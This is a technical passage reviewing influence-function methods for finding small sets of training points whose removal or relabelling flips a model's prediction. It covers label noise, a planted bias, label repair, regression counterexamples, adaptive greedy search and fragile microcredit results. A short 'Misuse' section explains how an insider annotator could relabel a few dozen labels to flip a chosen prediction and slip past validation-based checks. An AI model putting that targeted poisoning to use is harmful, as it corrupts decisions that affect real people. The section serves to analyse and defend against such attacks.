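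On movie reviews and tweets, where the classes are balanced, removing points produced more confirmed flips than relabelling them. The relabelling search proposed a set for every test point in these datasets, but between a quarter and a third of the sets did not flip the prediction when the model was retrained. On essays, about half of the relabelling sets failed this check.

In a model with one feature, the same kind of estimate can make the removal search find nothing and the relabelling search stop too soon. Suppose all 100 training points have the feature value 1, and 95 of them are positive. Logistic regression with no intercept and no penalty gives each point a 0.95 probability of being positive, with θ = ln 19, about 2.94. A test point with the feature value 0.2 has a score of 0.59 and a probability of 0.64. Its prediction flips only when θ turns negative, which requires a majority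 of negative labels, so the relabelling number is 46 and the removal number is 91.

The influence function gives an estimated change in the test point's probability of about −0.0097 for relabelling one positive and about −0.0005 for removing one. The relabelling search stops after 15 points, but retraining with those 15 new labels gives the test point a probability of 0.57, so the prediction stays positive. The removal search goes through all 95 positives, reaches an estimated probability of only 0.60, and returns nothing.

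Both errors come from the curvature. With every point fitted at 0.95, the curvature is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. It rises to 0.25, more than five times as much, by the time the labels are evenly mixed, so each further relabelling moves the parameter less. For removal, the fixed estimate also misses that the remaining positives have larger errors as the fit gets worse, which makes each deletion do more than the one before it.

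Yang, Xu and Yu did not investigate why their sets failed. The curvature explanation fits the essays, where the model separates the two classes almost perfectly. It fits the tweets less obviously, because the model with word counts gets only 70% of test tweets right, although it may fit its training tweets much better. If the only problem is that the sets are too small, one could fix them with little extra computation by continuing down the ranking, retraining every so often, and stopping when the prediction flips.

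Yang, Xu and Yu also compared their ranking with six others on movie reviews, relabelling the top points in each ranking and retraining. Across 100 test reviews, relabelling by their ranking changed the predicted probabilities most. The ranking therefore seems useful even where the stopping point is wrong.

### How small the sets are

Average set sizes on data without added noise, over a random subset of test points, were as follows.

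| Task | Training points | Removal, Algorithm 1 | Removal, Algorithm 2 | Relabelling | Relabelling, share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 21,120 | 965 | 440 | 67 | 0.3% |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 713 | 637 | 139 | 2.0% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 769 | 412 | 49 | 0.5% |

On the loan and hate speech data, relabelling needs between a sixth and a sixteenth as many points as removal. Some of that advantage may not be real, because Yang, Xu and Yu don't say whether their averages include sets that failed the retraining check. If they do, those sets lower the relabelling average.

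The removal averages for movie reviews, 713 and 637, are also puzzling because they don't match earlier results. Yang, Jain and Wallace had reported averages of 247 and 151 for the two removal algorithms with word counts, and 484 and 303 with BERT features. The hate speech averages, however, are close to the earlier 808 and 415 for word counts. Neither paper explains the difference for movie reviews. It affects the comparison between relabelling and removal, because 139 relabelled reviews is far fewer than 637 removals but only slightly fewer than 151.

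In the abstract of the conference version, Yang, Xu and Yu state that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can "always" flip a prediction. Their results don't support this. The average set for movie reviews is slightly above 2%, so some sets must be larger. The search found no set for 23% of essays with word counts and 39% of loans, and retraining confirmed a flip for at most 87% of test points on any task. The claim could still be true for some of these tasks, since the search may have missed small sets that flip the prediction, but the experiments can't establish it. The abstract of another version has "fewer than 1%" and "often" instead, which fits the results for loans and hate speech but not for movie reviews.

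As with removal, Yang, Xu and Yu found that some confident predictions on the hate speech posts had small sets. They again measured confidence by the probability's distance from 0.5, although the threshold for this task is 0.25. A prediction of 0.24 looks fairly confident by that measure but is almost at the threshold, so its set is likely to be small. Distance from 0.25 would have been a fairer measure. On some of the other data sets, set size and probability were highly correlated.

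### Set size under label noise

Yang, Xu and Yu tested whether set size reflects label quality by flipping from 0% to 90% of the labels, in steps of ten percentage points. Average set size fell as the share of flipped labels rose to 50%, then grew again. Accuracy did not noticeably decline until more than 30% of the labels were flipped.

The 100-point example behaves the same way. It starts with 60 positives and a relabelling number of 11. Flipping 10% of the labels in each class leaves 58 positives and lowers the relabelling number to 9. At 30% noise, there are 54 positives and the number is 5. The model still predicts "positive", so its accuracy hasn't changed, but the vote margin has shrunk by more than half. At 90% noise, only 42 positives remain, so the model predicts "negative", and reversing that prediction requires relabelling eight points.

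Set size can therefore signal a problem that accuracy does not yet show. But noise also moves the predicted probabilities towards the threshold, so average confidence, which takes very little computation, might have given the same signal. Yang, Xu and Yu compared set size only with accuracy.

Set size would also be hard to use to gauge noise in new data. As a share of the training data, sets for clean movie reviews are about six times as large as those for clean loans, so an average set size is difficult to interpret without a clean version of the same data for comparison. A model trained on mostly reversed labels can also have large sets and be confidently wrong.

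### Which method picks out the wrong labels

In a second noise experiment, Yang, Xu and Yu flipped 30% of the training labels. For each test point that the model then misclassified, they counted how many members of the set had flipped labels.

| Task | Removal, Algorithm 2: wrong labels in the average set | Relabelling: wrong labels in the average set |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 45.6 of 72.6 (63%) | 11.6 of 34.5 (34%) |
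| Movie reviews | 1.8 of 3.9 (46%) | 0.8 of 2.1 (38%) |
| Hate speech | 104.2 of 125.2 (83%) | 55.8 of 64.0 (87%) |

They conclude that relabelling is the better way to identify noisy points, because it flips the prediction while touching fewer correct labels. The counts support this, but the proportions are less favourable. On loans, 34% of the points in a relabelling set have wrong labels, only slightly more than the 30% expected in a random sample of the training data. The proportion is nearly twice as high in the removal sets. Hate speech is the only dataset where the relabelling sets have a higher proportion of wrong labels than the removal sets, and the difference is small.

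The difference between the formulas may explain this. Suppose two training points have positive labels and are equally similar to the test point. The model gives the first label, which is wrong, a probability of 0.1, and the second, which is right, a probability of 0.9. The removal estimate weights each point by its error, so the wrong label counts nine times as much as the right one. The relabelling estimate gives both the same weight, so it doesn't use the poor fit, which was good evidence that the first label was wrong.

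Relabelling is more useful than removal once someone suspects particular labels. Suppose a reviewer reads a removal set and decides that ten of its labels are wrong. Retraining with those labels corrected shows what the model would have predicted if they had been right from the start. For someone contesting a decision, this is more relevant than the result of deleting the examples. The two results can differ because a corrected example still affects the model's predictions on similar inputs.

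### A planted bias

Wrong labels do more harm when they are concentrated in one group. Yang, Xu and Yu arbitrarily tagged 40% of the applicants in the loan data X and 60% Y. They then changed the label of 90% of the creditworthy X applicants to "default" and trained a model on the changed data. The model wrongly predicted that 46 test applicants with tag X and 68 with tag Y would default.

They ran the relabelling search on each of these applicants and measured what share of the set it found had planted labels. The average was 60% for tag X and 23% for tag Y. They conclude that the planted bias caused most of the errors on X applicants, while the errors on Y applicants probably had other causes, such as a model too simple for the data.

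Half of the original loans were defaults. If the tag is unrelated to repayment, the planted labels make up about 18% of the training set and about 26% of the points now labelled "default". A search for changes that would reverse a default prediction will mostly choose from the points labelled "default", so 26% is a rough baseline for chance. The 23% for tag Y is close to that baseline, and the 60% for tag X is well over twice it.

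This is good evidence that the sets can help an auditor find a biased group of labels, but weaker evidence about what caused any one error. The direct test would be to restore the planted labels, retrain, and count how many of the 46 X applicants the model then gets right. Yang, Xu and Yu do not report doing this. An auditor would also have a harder job than they did, because they knew which labels they had changed and the tag that marked the group was one of the model's features.

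### Using influence to repair labels

Kong and colleagues had already combined the two estimates in the way the noise results support, using removal to find harmful training points and relabelling to correct them. A point counts as harmful if removing it would lower the loss on a small validation set with trustworthy labels. They give every sufficiently harmful point the other label and retrain the model.

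Relabelling these points provably lowers the estimated test loss more than discarding them. Relabelling a point has 1/(1 − p) times the estimated effect of removing it, where p is the probability the model gives the point's current label, so if removing a point helps, relabelling it helps more. For a point fitted at 0.95, this multiplies a small estimated benefit by 20. The proof covers only estimated loss because it relies on first-order estimates and assumes that the effects of individual points add up.

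Experiments by Kong and colleagues show that relabelling too many examples can make a model worse. On 11,684 images of two handwritten digits with clean labels, relabelling the 71 most harmful images reduced the test loss of a logistic regression from 0.0245 to 0.0207, but relabelling 530 raised it to 0.0903. Most of those 530 presumably had correct labels and a slightly positive harm score. When the researchers first corrupted 80% of the labels, relabelling 6,589 images reduced the loss from 1.60 to 0.04. The method works very well when many labels are wrong but can increase the loss when few are, and the user has to choose the cut-off.

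Relabelling depends heavily on the trusted validation set. With 40% of the labels wrong, the uncorrected loss was 0.52. Relabelling reduced it to 0.34 with 100 trusted images and to 0.08 with 1,000. The best competing method, which only discards points, reached 0.49 and 0.24, respectively. A flipping set for a single test point is found without trusted data, which is one reason to expect so many of its labels to be correct.

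Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, also scored training points against many trusted examples. They trained a small neural network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling a fifth of the 9s as 4s, then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network got wrong. One cut-off caught almost 90% of the changed labels and flagged only 0.4% of the others, which is roughly 1,070 wrong labels found and about 40 false alarms. This precision is striking given that they used a crude version of the Hessian that keeps only its diagonal, though 4s and 9s are an easy case. On chest X-rays, where they had hidden a fifth of the positive diagnoses, the wrong labels tended to get higher scores.

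With more than two classes, a repair method must also choose the new label. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) scores every possible class for a training image and picks the one with the largest estimated benefit on a clean validation set. Its main proposal is to compute influence at parameters where the validation loss is both low and flat, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. On a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset with real annotators' mistakes, requiring flatness improved the accuracy of the chosen labels by 12%.

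Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, build on Kong and colleagues' work to detect anomalies in time series such as heart recordings. Such training data usually contains some unmarked anomalies, and a detector that treats them as normal learns to ignore them. Zhou and colleagues relabel a supposedly normal segment as an anomaly if its estimated influence on validation loss is at all harmful, which puts the cut-off at zero. On Kong's clean digits, a cut-off close to zero was the setting that made the model worse, so whether zero is a good choice probably depends on how many hidden anomalies the data contains. Zhou and colleagues' detector beat earlier methods at various levels of contamination.

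### Misuse

A method that finds the labels on which a prediction depends could also help someone change that prediction dishonestly. Relabelling suits this purpose better than deletion because it takes fewer changes, keeps the number of examples the same, and leaves every input genuine. Labels also often come from people outside the organisation that trains the model, such as contract annotators or users whose feedback becomes training data.

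Finding which labels to change requires the training data, the model's features and the particular input. An outsider seldom has all three, but an insider may. Changing a hate speech prediction requires relabelling an average of 49 of the 9,632 examples, and a single annotator could plausibly control that many labels. The annotator could also pass off individual changes as honest disagreement about borderline posts.

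The repair methods above might miss such an attack. They identify labels that harm predictions across a validation set, and a few dozen changes aimed at one input may hardly affect the average performance on that set. Having several independent annotators label each point is a more direct defence, especially for the points that the search ranks highest for a sensitive decision. If a flipping set passes the retraining check, its size is only an upper bound on the number of labels an attacker would need to change.

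Relabelling can also change how a model treats whole groups. In *Label Flipping for Group Fairness*, Thandri and Pradhan (2025) sharply reduced the bias of models on several real data sets by choosing a small fraction of the training labels to flip. Someone could also choose flips that increase bias, as the planted loan labels did.

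## Regression examples in which influence rankings choose the wrong points

The searches on text data often found no flipping set, but a small one may still have existed. In linear regression, a short formula gives the exact effect of any removal, so the answer is easier to check. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that influence rankings can choose the wrong points even in ordinary least squares. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found such errors in simulated and real data.

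A regression outputs a number instead of a class, so in this section a prediction flips when the number changes sign.

### Points with high leverage

Let $e_i$ be the residual of training point $i$, which is its label minus the value the model fits to it. Removing the point changes the prediction for the test point $x_t$ by exactly

$$\Delta f_i = -\frac{x_t^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$$

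Here $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, and $h_i$ is the point's *leverage*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the point's label affects its own fitted value. If the leverage is 0.81, raising the label by 1 raises the fitted value by 0.81.

The influence function gives the same expression without the denominator $1-h_i$. A point with high leverage pulls the model towards itself, so its residual is small and the influence function underestimates the effect of removing it. Dividing the residual by $1-h_i$ gives the point's residual under a model trained without it.

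A regression with one feature, no intercept and 17 training points has a fitted slope of 0.4, so it predicts 0.4 for a test point with input 1.

| Training point | Input | Label | Residual | Leverage | Estimated drop in prediction | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far point | 9 | 4.6 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.090 | 0.474 |
| Near point | 2 | 6.8 | 6 | 0.04 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Each of 15 others | 1 | −1 | −1.4 | 0.01 | −0.014 | −0.014 |

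The influence ranking puts the near point first, although removing the far point has almost four times the effect. A search that adds up the estimates predicts a total drop of 0.21 from removing both points. Removing any of the others would raise the prediction, so the search stops at an estimated prediction of 0.19 and returns nothing. Yet removing the far point alone takes the prediction to −0.074, so the removal number is 1.

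Hu and colleagues proved that an influence ranking can choose the wrong point whenever two points have different leverages. In their proof, every other label lies exactly on a line or plane, and some choice of errors at the two points makes the ranking choose the wrong one. Their test point is a weighted average of the two inputs, which simplifies the algebra, but the result also holds for a range of test points around it.

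Huang and colleagues measured the error by moving one outlier away from 1,000 points that followed a slope of −1. The outlier's input and label values were always equal, so it pulled the slope towards +1.

| Outlier's input and label | Influence estimate of the change in slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 2.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000002 | 2.03 |

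With the outlier at 10,000, its estimate is about 100,000 times too small, but it still ranks first. At one million, an ordinary point in the middle of the data has an estimate about four times as large as the outlier's, so that point ranks first. In this example, the error in one point's estimate must be extreme to change the ranking, though a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit can produce a data value that causes such an error. A much smaller error is enough to make the estimated number of removals wrong.

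### Similar points amplify one another

Correcting for leverage makes the estimate exact for one removal but not for a group. Suppose the training set contains c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h. Hu and colleagues show that removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. With c = 3 and h = 0.3 the ratio is 3 × 0.7/0.1 = 21, whereas additivity gives 3. After one copy goes, the other two still hold the model in place. After all three go, nothing does. As h approaches 1/c, the ratio grows without limit.

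In the 100-point example, each point has a leverage of only 1/100, so amplification builds up slowly over many removals. Removing a few high-leverage points can produce it at once.

We can see how amplification affects a search by replacing the far point in the regression above with two identical points at input 6. The fitted slope is again 0.4.

| Training point | Input | Label | Influence estimate of the drop | Actual drop, removed alone |
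|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 twins | 6 | 3.4 | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| Near point | 2 | 6.8 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Each of 24 others | 1 | −0.6 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

Removing both twins lowers the prediction by 0.429, to −0.029, so two removals flip its sign. The influence estimates for the twins and the near point add up to only 0.24, and their exact single-point effects to only 0.31, so a search based on either set of numbers returns nothing.

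Statisticians call this masking, because each influential point hides the effect of the others. Huang and colleagues proved that as two points move away from the rest of the data together, the sum of their exact individual effects tends to zero, while the effect of removing both generally does not.

Another simulation covered a case that could easily arise in practice, a data set containing two groups. A thousand points near input 0 followed a slope of −1, and ten points near input 25 pulled the overall slope above 0.5. The ten points ranked most influential included eight from the small group and two from the large one. Refitting without those ten gave a slope of 0.28, while removing the whole small group instead gave −0.99.

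### Points that cancel

Two points can each lower a prediction when removed alone, yet lower it less when removed together than one of them does by itself. This cannot happen in a one-feature regression without an intercept, but it can when a line is free to tilt. Consider ten points:

| Number of points | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 1 | −3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.725 |

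The fitted line is flat at 0.4, and the test point has input 0. Removing the right-hand end point takes the prediction to −0.044, which flips its sign. Removing the left-hand end point instead takes it to 0.178. Removing both takes it to 0.025, which is still positive, even though adding the two separate changes would put it well below zero.

Both end points lie above the original line and pull it up. Removing the right-hand point tilts the line so steeply that its left end rises above the left-hand point, which then pulls the line down. Removing that point too raises the prediction again.

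An influence search estimates a drop of 0.2 for the right-hand point, 0.1 for the left-hand one and 0.0375 for each point at −0.5. It therefore selects five points to bring the total estimated drop past 0.4, but retraining without them gives 0.025. Underestimating the effects only made the flipping set larger than necessary in the 100-point example, but here the larger set fails the retraining check, even though removing the right-hand point alone would have passed. Retraining after each removal would have shown that the first was enough.

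Hu and colleagues proved that ranking by exact single-point effects can choose the wrong pair whenever the two points have non-zero cross-leverage, meaning that the label of one affects the fitted value at the other. In most real data, nearly every pair of points has some cross-leverage. But the proof relies on specially chosen labels, so it shows that cancellation is possible, not how common it is.

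### Failures with and without re-running the analysis

Huang and colleagues asked whether removing at most 1% of the data could change the sign of a regression coefficient. The formulas above still apply, because a coefficient is the model's output for an input with 1 in that feature and 0 in all the others.

They define two kinds of failure, both for cases where removing a small enough set of points would flip the sign. A *failure without re-run* occurs when the method's estimate indicates that no such set exists. A *failure with re-run* occurs when someone removes the points the method selected and refits the model, but the sign stays the same. They are less concerned about false alarms, which a single re-run exposes.

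The table compares influence rankings, rankings by exact single-point effects, and adaptive greedy search, which refits the model after every removal.

| Data | Points whose removal flips the sign | Influence estimate alone | Influence ranking with re-run | Exact single effects with re-run | Adaptive greedy search with exact effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier (simulated) | 1 of 1,001 | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
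| Two groups (simulated) | 10 of 1,010 | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Inputs nearly constant except in a small group (simulated) | 10 of 1,010 | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Gene activity in mouse brain cells | 172 of 65,539 | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| House prices and pool size | 3 of 340 | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of about 130 | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
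| Tree measurements | 1 of 101 | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Shrub measurements | 2 of about 560 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

On the sparrow and tree data, the influence ranking identified the right point, but the estimated effect of removing it was too small. Re-running the analysis without that point corrected the error. On the tree data, the estimated coefficient after removal was 0.017, while the refitted one was −0.012. Refitting once takes little computation and is a useful precaution even when the estimate predicts no change.

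Re-running did not help when the ranking had chosen the wrong points. In the gene data, removing the 656 cells ranked most influential, the full 1%, lowered the coefficient from 0.54 to 0.36. Removing a different 172 cells, about a quarter as many, produced about three times the change and took the coefficient barely below zero, to −0.003.

Huang and colleagues selected most of these examples to expose failures, so the table cannot show how often influence rankings fail in practice. They also thinned the housing and sparrow data so that the decisive points made up about 1% of the sample. On the full housing data, both one-pass rankings already failed when the limit was 0.2%. In every failure, the points responsible had very high leverage, and a scatter plot would have revealed many of them. Plotting the data is one of the paper's main recommendations, though this is harder for text or images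 with thousands of features.

The influence search on word counts found no flipping set for 88% of essay predictions, but some of those predictions may also have had small ones. Although the models' penalty on large parameters lowers leverage, unusual essays or clusters of similar ones could still have caused the search to miss such sets.

### Adaptive greedy search

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021) warned that adding up single-point effects can give a "false sense of robustness", and developed adaptive greedy search, an idea Belsley, Kuh and Welsch had sketched in 1980. The search removes the most influential point, refits the model, recalculates every remaining point's influence, and repeats until the prediction flips or the search reaches a limit. Removing one member of a cluster raises the recalculated effects of the others, so they are no longer hidden.

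In the example with twins, the search first removes the near point, and the prediction falls to 0.275. Removing one twin lowers it to 0.1, and removing the other lowers it to −0.6. The search has found a flipping set of three points where the one-pass rankings found none, but the removal number is two. It misses the smallest set because it first removes the most influential single point, which is not in that set, and never puts a point back. Returning the near point to the training data and refitting would show that removing the twins is enough.

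In the cancellation example, adaptive greedy search flips the prediction with its first removal. Hu and colleagues proved more generally that, for cancelling points, the search finds the most influential set of up to two points if that set contains the most influential single point. The result is false without this condition, and they were unable to extend it to larger sets. The proof uses the same special labels and test point as their counterexamples.

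Hu and colleagues also tested larger groups in a simulated data set of 1,000 points, which contained two clusters of 50 that pulled the model in opposite directions. One-pass and adaptive search performed similarly up to 50 removals. Beyond that, adaptive search did clearly better because it could account for the cluster already removed.

Amplification can still make adaptive greedy search fail. Huang and colleagues packed ten outliers so tightly that each had a leverage of at most about 0.1 and almost no residual. Removing any one of them hardly changed the slope, so the search started with ordinary points and never identified the cluster. The team found no realistic data on which adaptive greedy search with exact effects failed. Konrad and Kuschnig later used an exact search to find a persistent failure in a microcredit trial in Mongolia, though greedy search usually came close to the optimum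 on their other data.

The adaptive search is less reliable when it uses influence estimates instead of exact effects at each step. In the one-outlier example, the search using estimates removed an ordinary point first, as the one-pass ranking did. Refitting accounts for the points already removed, but it doesn't fix errors in the estimates used to choose the next one.

### Concrete, waveforms and handwritten digits

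Hu and colleagues compared one-pass and adaptive search on three real tasks, each with 50 test points. They trained a linear regression to predict the compressive strength of concrete, a logistic regression to distinguish two classes of waveform, and a small neural network with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The concrete data had 1,030 samples and the waveform data 3,254, including the test points. The network trained on 5,000 images.

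For the concrete data, both searches used exact single-point effects, so any difference there came from refitting. For the other two tasks, they used influence estimates. At every set size tested, adaptive search changed the model's output more on average and did better on more of the test points.

Hu and colleagues trained five neural networks for each set and averaged the results to reduce the effect of randomness in training. They also repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds. Adaptive search remained better overall, though how often it gave the better result varied between seeds.

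The experiments measured how much each output changed, not how many predictions flipped. For the classifiers, the output was the log-odds of the correct class, so a larger change brings a correct prediction closer to flipping. But Hu and colleagues did not search for the smallest set whose removal flips a prediction, and the results don't show how many fewer points would need to be removed with adaptive search.

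The regression experiments finished within 20 seconds and the logistic regression within two minutes, but the network took 28 hours, or about 34 minutes per test image, even with two shortcuts. The search removed five images at a time, and each new network started from the previous network's parameters, which cut training from 30 passes through the data to eight. Removing five images at once brings back some of the additivity error, since the search ignores interactions within each batch.

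For least squares, the extra computing time for adaptive greedy search is usually acceptable. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 features, Huang and colleagues timed the one-pass influence ranking at 0.03 seconds and adaptive greedy search with exact effects at 76 seconds. They recommend the adaptive search to anyone who has time to run it. Three optimisation-based methods designed for least squares took longer, in one case about an hour, and each failed on at least one of the real data sets.

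### Corrections that avoid refitting

In the rescaled influence function of Rubinstein and Hopkins, the separate Newton step for each point restores the missing factor of 1/(1 − h). For logistic regression, with $H$ again the Hessian of the average loss, the leverage is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{N}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$$

The calculation reuses the inverse Hessian, and in their experiments it added negligible running time.

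This correction also helps explain why Koh and colleagues found that influence estimates ranked groups well but understated their effects. If every point has similar leverage, leaving out the correction shrinks all the estimates by about the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Rubinstein and Hopkins found an exception in a classifier of cat and dog images, where ordinary influence ranked groups of training points incorrectly but the rescaled version did not.

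They also added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data of a classifier that distinguished trucks from cars. Ordinary influence badly underestimated how much removing this copy would change the prediction for that image, while the rescaled estimate was much closer. The correction therefore suits a prediction that depends on one unusual example. It does not help in the example with twins, where even the exact effects of removing each point alone add up to less than the effect of removing them together.

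Estimating the effect of a group requires information about how its members interact. In least squares, the exact effect of removing a set S is

$$\Delta f(S) = -x_t^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X_S^{\top}\,(I-M)^{-1}e_S$$

Here $X_S$ and $e_S$ contain the inputs and residuals of the removed points, and the matrix $M$ has their leverages on its diagonal and their cross-leverages elsewhere. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that also covers ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. The effect of any one set is therefore easy to calculate, but choosing which set to test is difficult.

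The inverse matrix can be expanded as

$$(I-M)^{-1} = I + M + M^2 + \cdots$$

Keeping only $I$ gives the ordinary influence estimate. A second-order estimate keeps $I + M$, which includes pairwise interactions. For the twins, it raises the estimated drop from 0.12 to 0.21, about half the true 0.43. But it gives 0.25 for removing one twin and the near point, so it still ranks the wrong pair higher. Higher-order terms matter when leverage is high, which is also when the ordinary estimate is least accurate.

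A second-order estimate also makes the search harder, because sorting no longer finds the best set. Choosing which points to remove becomes a quadratic optimisation problem, which Hu and colleagues suggest solving approximately. They show that the standard guarantee for greedy algorithms, that they reach at least 63% of the best possible value, probably does not apply. The guarantee requires each added point to contribute less as the set grows, but amplification makes each added point contribute more.

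For nonlinear models, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a different pairwise term. The method keeps the ordinary estimate of how the parameters move and improves the estimate of how that movement changes the output. On six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to a nine-layer image network, its estimates tracked the results of retraining much better than ordinary influence did. They also did better than an earlier second-order method by Basu, You and Feizi, which corrects the parameter change but is less reliable for nonlinear models.

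Their pairwise term would not help with any of the regression examples above, because it depends on the second derivative of the output with respect to the parameters, which is zero for a linear prediction. That derivative is also zero for the score in logistic regression, whose sign decides the class at a threshold of 0.5. For flipping sets in these models, the error that matters is in the estimated parameter change, which the method does not correct.

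### Evaluation scores that assume additivity

The way researchers compare attribution methods may favour those that ignore interactions. A common measure is the Linear Datamodeling Score. To calculate it, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output on a test point. The attribution method assigns a number to each training point, and the sum of these numbers over a subset is the predicted output for the model trained on it. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

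Hu and colleagues ask whether a high score reflects better attribution or just a closer fit to the additive assumption. The score is computed from one number per point, so a method that correctly estimates the joint effect of the twins cannot use that estimate. It can at best give each point a number that works well on average over random subsets.

The subsets used to compute the rank correlation seldom leave out the groups of points whose removal matters most for a flipping set. If each subset is a random half of the data, it omits all ten members of a particular cluster only about once in 1,000 draws, so a method could miss the effect of removing the whole cluster and still score almost as well. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the estimates. Halving all of them leaves the score unchanged but at least roughly doubles the number of points a search needs to reach the threshold.

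Hu and colleagues don't report an experiment in which the score ranks a worse method higher, so we don't know how much this matters in practice. The score is still reasonable for predicting how a model responds to random changes in its training data. A method meant to find flipping sets needs to be tested by removing deliberately chosen points, retraining the model, and recording which predictions flip and how many points each flip took.

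## Microcredit trials and an exact search

Broderick and colleagues asked how few observations one would have to drop from an economic study to overturn its conclusion. They looked for changes in the sign or statistical significance of an estimated effect, rather than in the class of a test point. Policymakers apply a study's result to people outside its sample, and surveys miss some households for reasons that may not be random. If dropping a few households turns an estimated benefit into a harm, the study is weak evidence that a slightly different population would benefit.

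Their first measure, the Maximum Influence Perturbation, is the largest change in the estimate that dropping at most a share α of the observations can cause. Their second is the smallest share whose removal changes the estimate by a chosen amount. When that amount is just enough to reverse the conclusion, multiplying this share by the sample size gives the removal number. They approximate both with the same kind of influence ranking as Algorithm 1, then refit the model once.

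How much a coefficient must change depends on the conclusion to be overturned. A positive coefficient β changes sign when it falls by more than β. It loses significance at the 5% level when the lower end of its confidence interval, β minus 1.96 standard errors, reaches zero. It becomes significantly negative when the upper end, β plus 1.96 standard errors, falls to zero. Dropping observations also changes the standard error, so the influence estimates for the two significance targets include that change.

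### Signal and noise

According to the influence estimate, dropping a share α is enough to reverse a conclusion when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma}\;\le\;\hat T_\alpha, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi_n^2$$

Here ψₙ is the influence of observation n on the estimate and N is the sample size. The *signal* Δ is the distance the estimate has to move. The *noise* σ̂ is how widely influence varies between observations. The *shape* T̂ is the combined influence of the dropped observations divided by the noise. At α = 1%, the shape is about 0.027 if the influences follow a normal distribution, and it cannot exceed 0.0995. Broderick and colleagues conclude that the ratio of signal to noise mostly determines whether a result is fragile.

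The noise also determines the standard error, which is σ̂/√N. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks towards zero, but the change one can cause by dropping 1% of the data does not. A result can therefore be highly significant and still depend on a small share of the observations.

In the averaging model, a prediction can be more standard errors from the threshold and yet flip when a smaller share of the data is deleted. In the 100-point example, the share of positives is 0.6, about two standard errors above the threshold, and flipping the prediction takes 21% of the data. If a million points include 505,000 positives, the share is ten standard errors above the threshold, but deleting 10,001 positives, or 1% of the data, flips the prediction. The second prediction is less fragile to wrong records, since ten thousand of them are less likely than 21. It is more fragile to a change of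 population, because a new population may easily differ from the sample by 1%.

Outliers add noise, which makes a result more fragile, but a result can be fragile without them. One study of cash transfers in Mexico excluded households with very high consumption, yet its estimated effects on the neighbours of recipients lost their significance in two survey periods when Broderick and colleagues dropped three observations. The effect on recipients was much more robust, and reversing its sign in the last period required dropping 697 observations, or 6.6% of the sample.

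### Seven trials

Microcredit programmes offer small loans to poor households, often to start or expand a business. Seven randomised trials in seven countries tested whether access to such loans raises business profit. Broderick and colleagues regressed profit on an intercept and a variable equal to 1 for households in the group offered access. The coefficient on that variable is the difference in average profit between that group and the control group.

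| Trial | Estimated effect (standard error) | Dropped to reverse the sign | Dropped to make the effect significant | Dropped for a significant effect of the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 1 | 40 |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 45 | 66 |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 1 | 32 |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 | 2 | 38 |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 2 | 30 |
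| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 4 | 58 |

Refitting confirmed every reversal in the table, so each count is an upper bound on the minimum number of removals needed. The Mexican trial was the largest, with 16,561 households, and the most sensitive. One household had an estimated influence of 4.95, so removing it was predicted to move the effect from −4.55 to 0.40. Refitting without it gave 0.398. The standard error fell from 5.88 to 3.19, so this household accounted for about 70% of the estimated sampling variance.

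None of the seven effects was significant, so it is unsurprising that their signs were easy to reverse. The Oregon Medicaid study compared people who had won a lottery for public health insurance with people who had not. It is a harder test because most of its health effects had p-values well below 0.01. Dropping between 0.3% and 1.2% of the sample still reversed the sign of every health effect.

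The influence estimate is less reliable when it identifies no small set of data that would change the result. Broderick and colleagues argue that no such set exists in that case, because the approximation would have identified it. The outlier examples from Huang and colleagues show that this inference can fail. The approximation also failed in a more complex model that pooled the seven trials. It predicted that dropping 0.5% of the data would lower the logarithm of one measure of variation between countries from −2.3 to −4.1, but refitting raised it to −0.2.

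### From a coefficient to a predicted value

The same influence calculation applies to a coefficient and to a predicted value, as in the earlier regression examples. The microcredit coefficient is the difference between two predictions, one for a household with access to loans and one for a household without.

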